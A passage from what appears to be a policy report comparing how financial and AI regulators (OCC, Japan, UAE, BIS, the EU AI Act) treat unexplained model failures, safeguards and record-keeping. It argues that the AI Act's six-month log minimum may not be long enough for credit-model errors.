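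| OCC framework for examiners, November 2026 (not enforceable) | Not required | Limited permissions, circuit breakers, human oversight | Enough to reconstruct significant actions |
| Japanese principles, for bought models | Not required | Validation with the best information available | – |
| UAE standards, for bought models | Full understanding of the model, though not of each failure | No use of a model the bank doesn't fully understand | – |
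| International guidance for insurers | Not required, but insurers should explain outcomes where they can | Simpler models, guardrails, human oversight, safe failure | Documentation of the guardrails and oversight |
| BIS paper (a proposal) | Not required, and the regulator could relax the standard for explanation | Stability tests, circuit breakers, use limits, output floors | Documentation of how the firm dealt with explainability |
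| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems (from December 2027) | The provider must investigate | Suspension, correction or withdrawal | Logs for at least six months |
| EU code for general-purpose models (voluntary) | Root-cause analysis after a serious incident | Measures to reduce serious risks | Documentation for authorities and for firms that use the model |

Nearly every row has a safeguard, and most have a record. Regulators have in practice accepted that a firm may run a system whose failures it can't explain, as long as it can limit them. Their acceptance shows what they consider workable, but it isn't evidence that the limits are enough. The American and European rules for the newest systems also have hardly any track record yet.

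Even the European duty is only to investigate, and a provider can investigate honestly and find nothing. Whether it finds the cause will depend partly on record-keeping, which looks like the easiest requirement to satisfy. A credit model's mistakes often emerge only when borrowers stop paying. If a lender grants a loan in January and the borrower defaults in October, a log kept for the AI Act's six-month minimum will have been gone since July, unless another law made the lender keep it longer. Even if the log survived, it might not be much use, because the Act requires a record of relevant events but doesn't specify that this must include everything the model received. A lender that wants to be able to replay the January decision will have to keep more than the Act requires, and keep it for longer.
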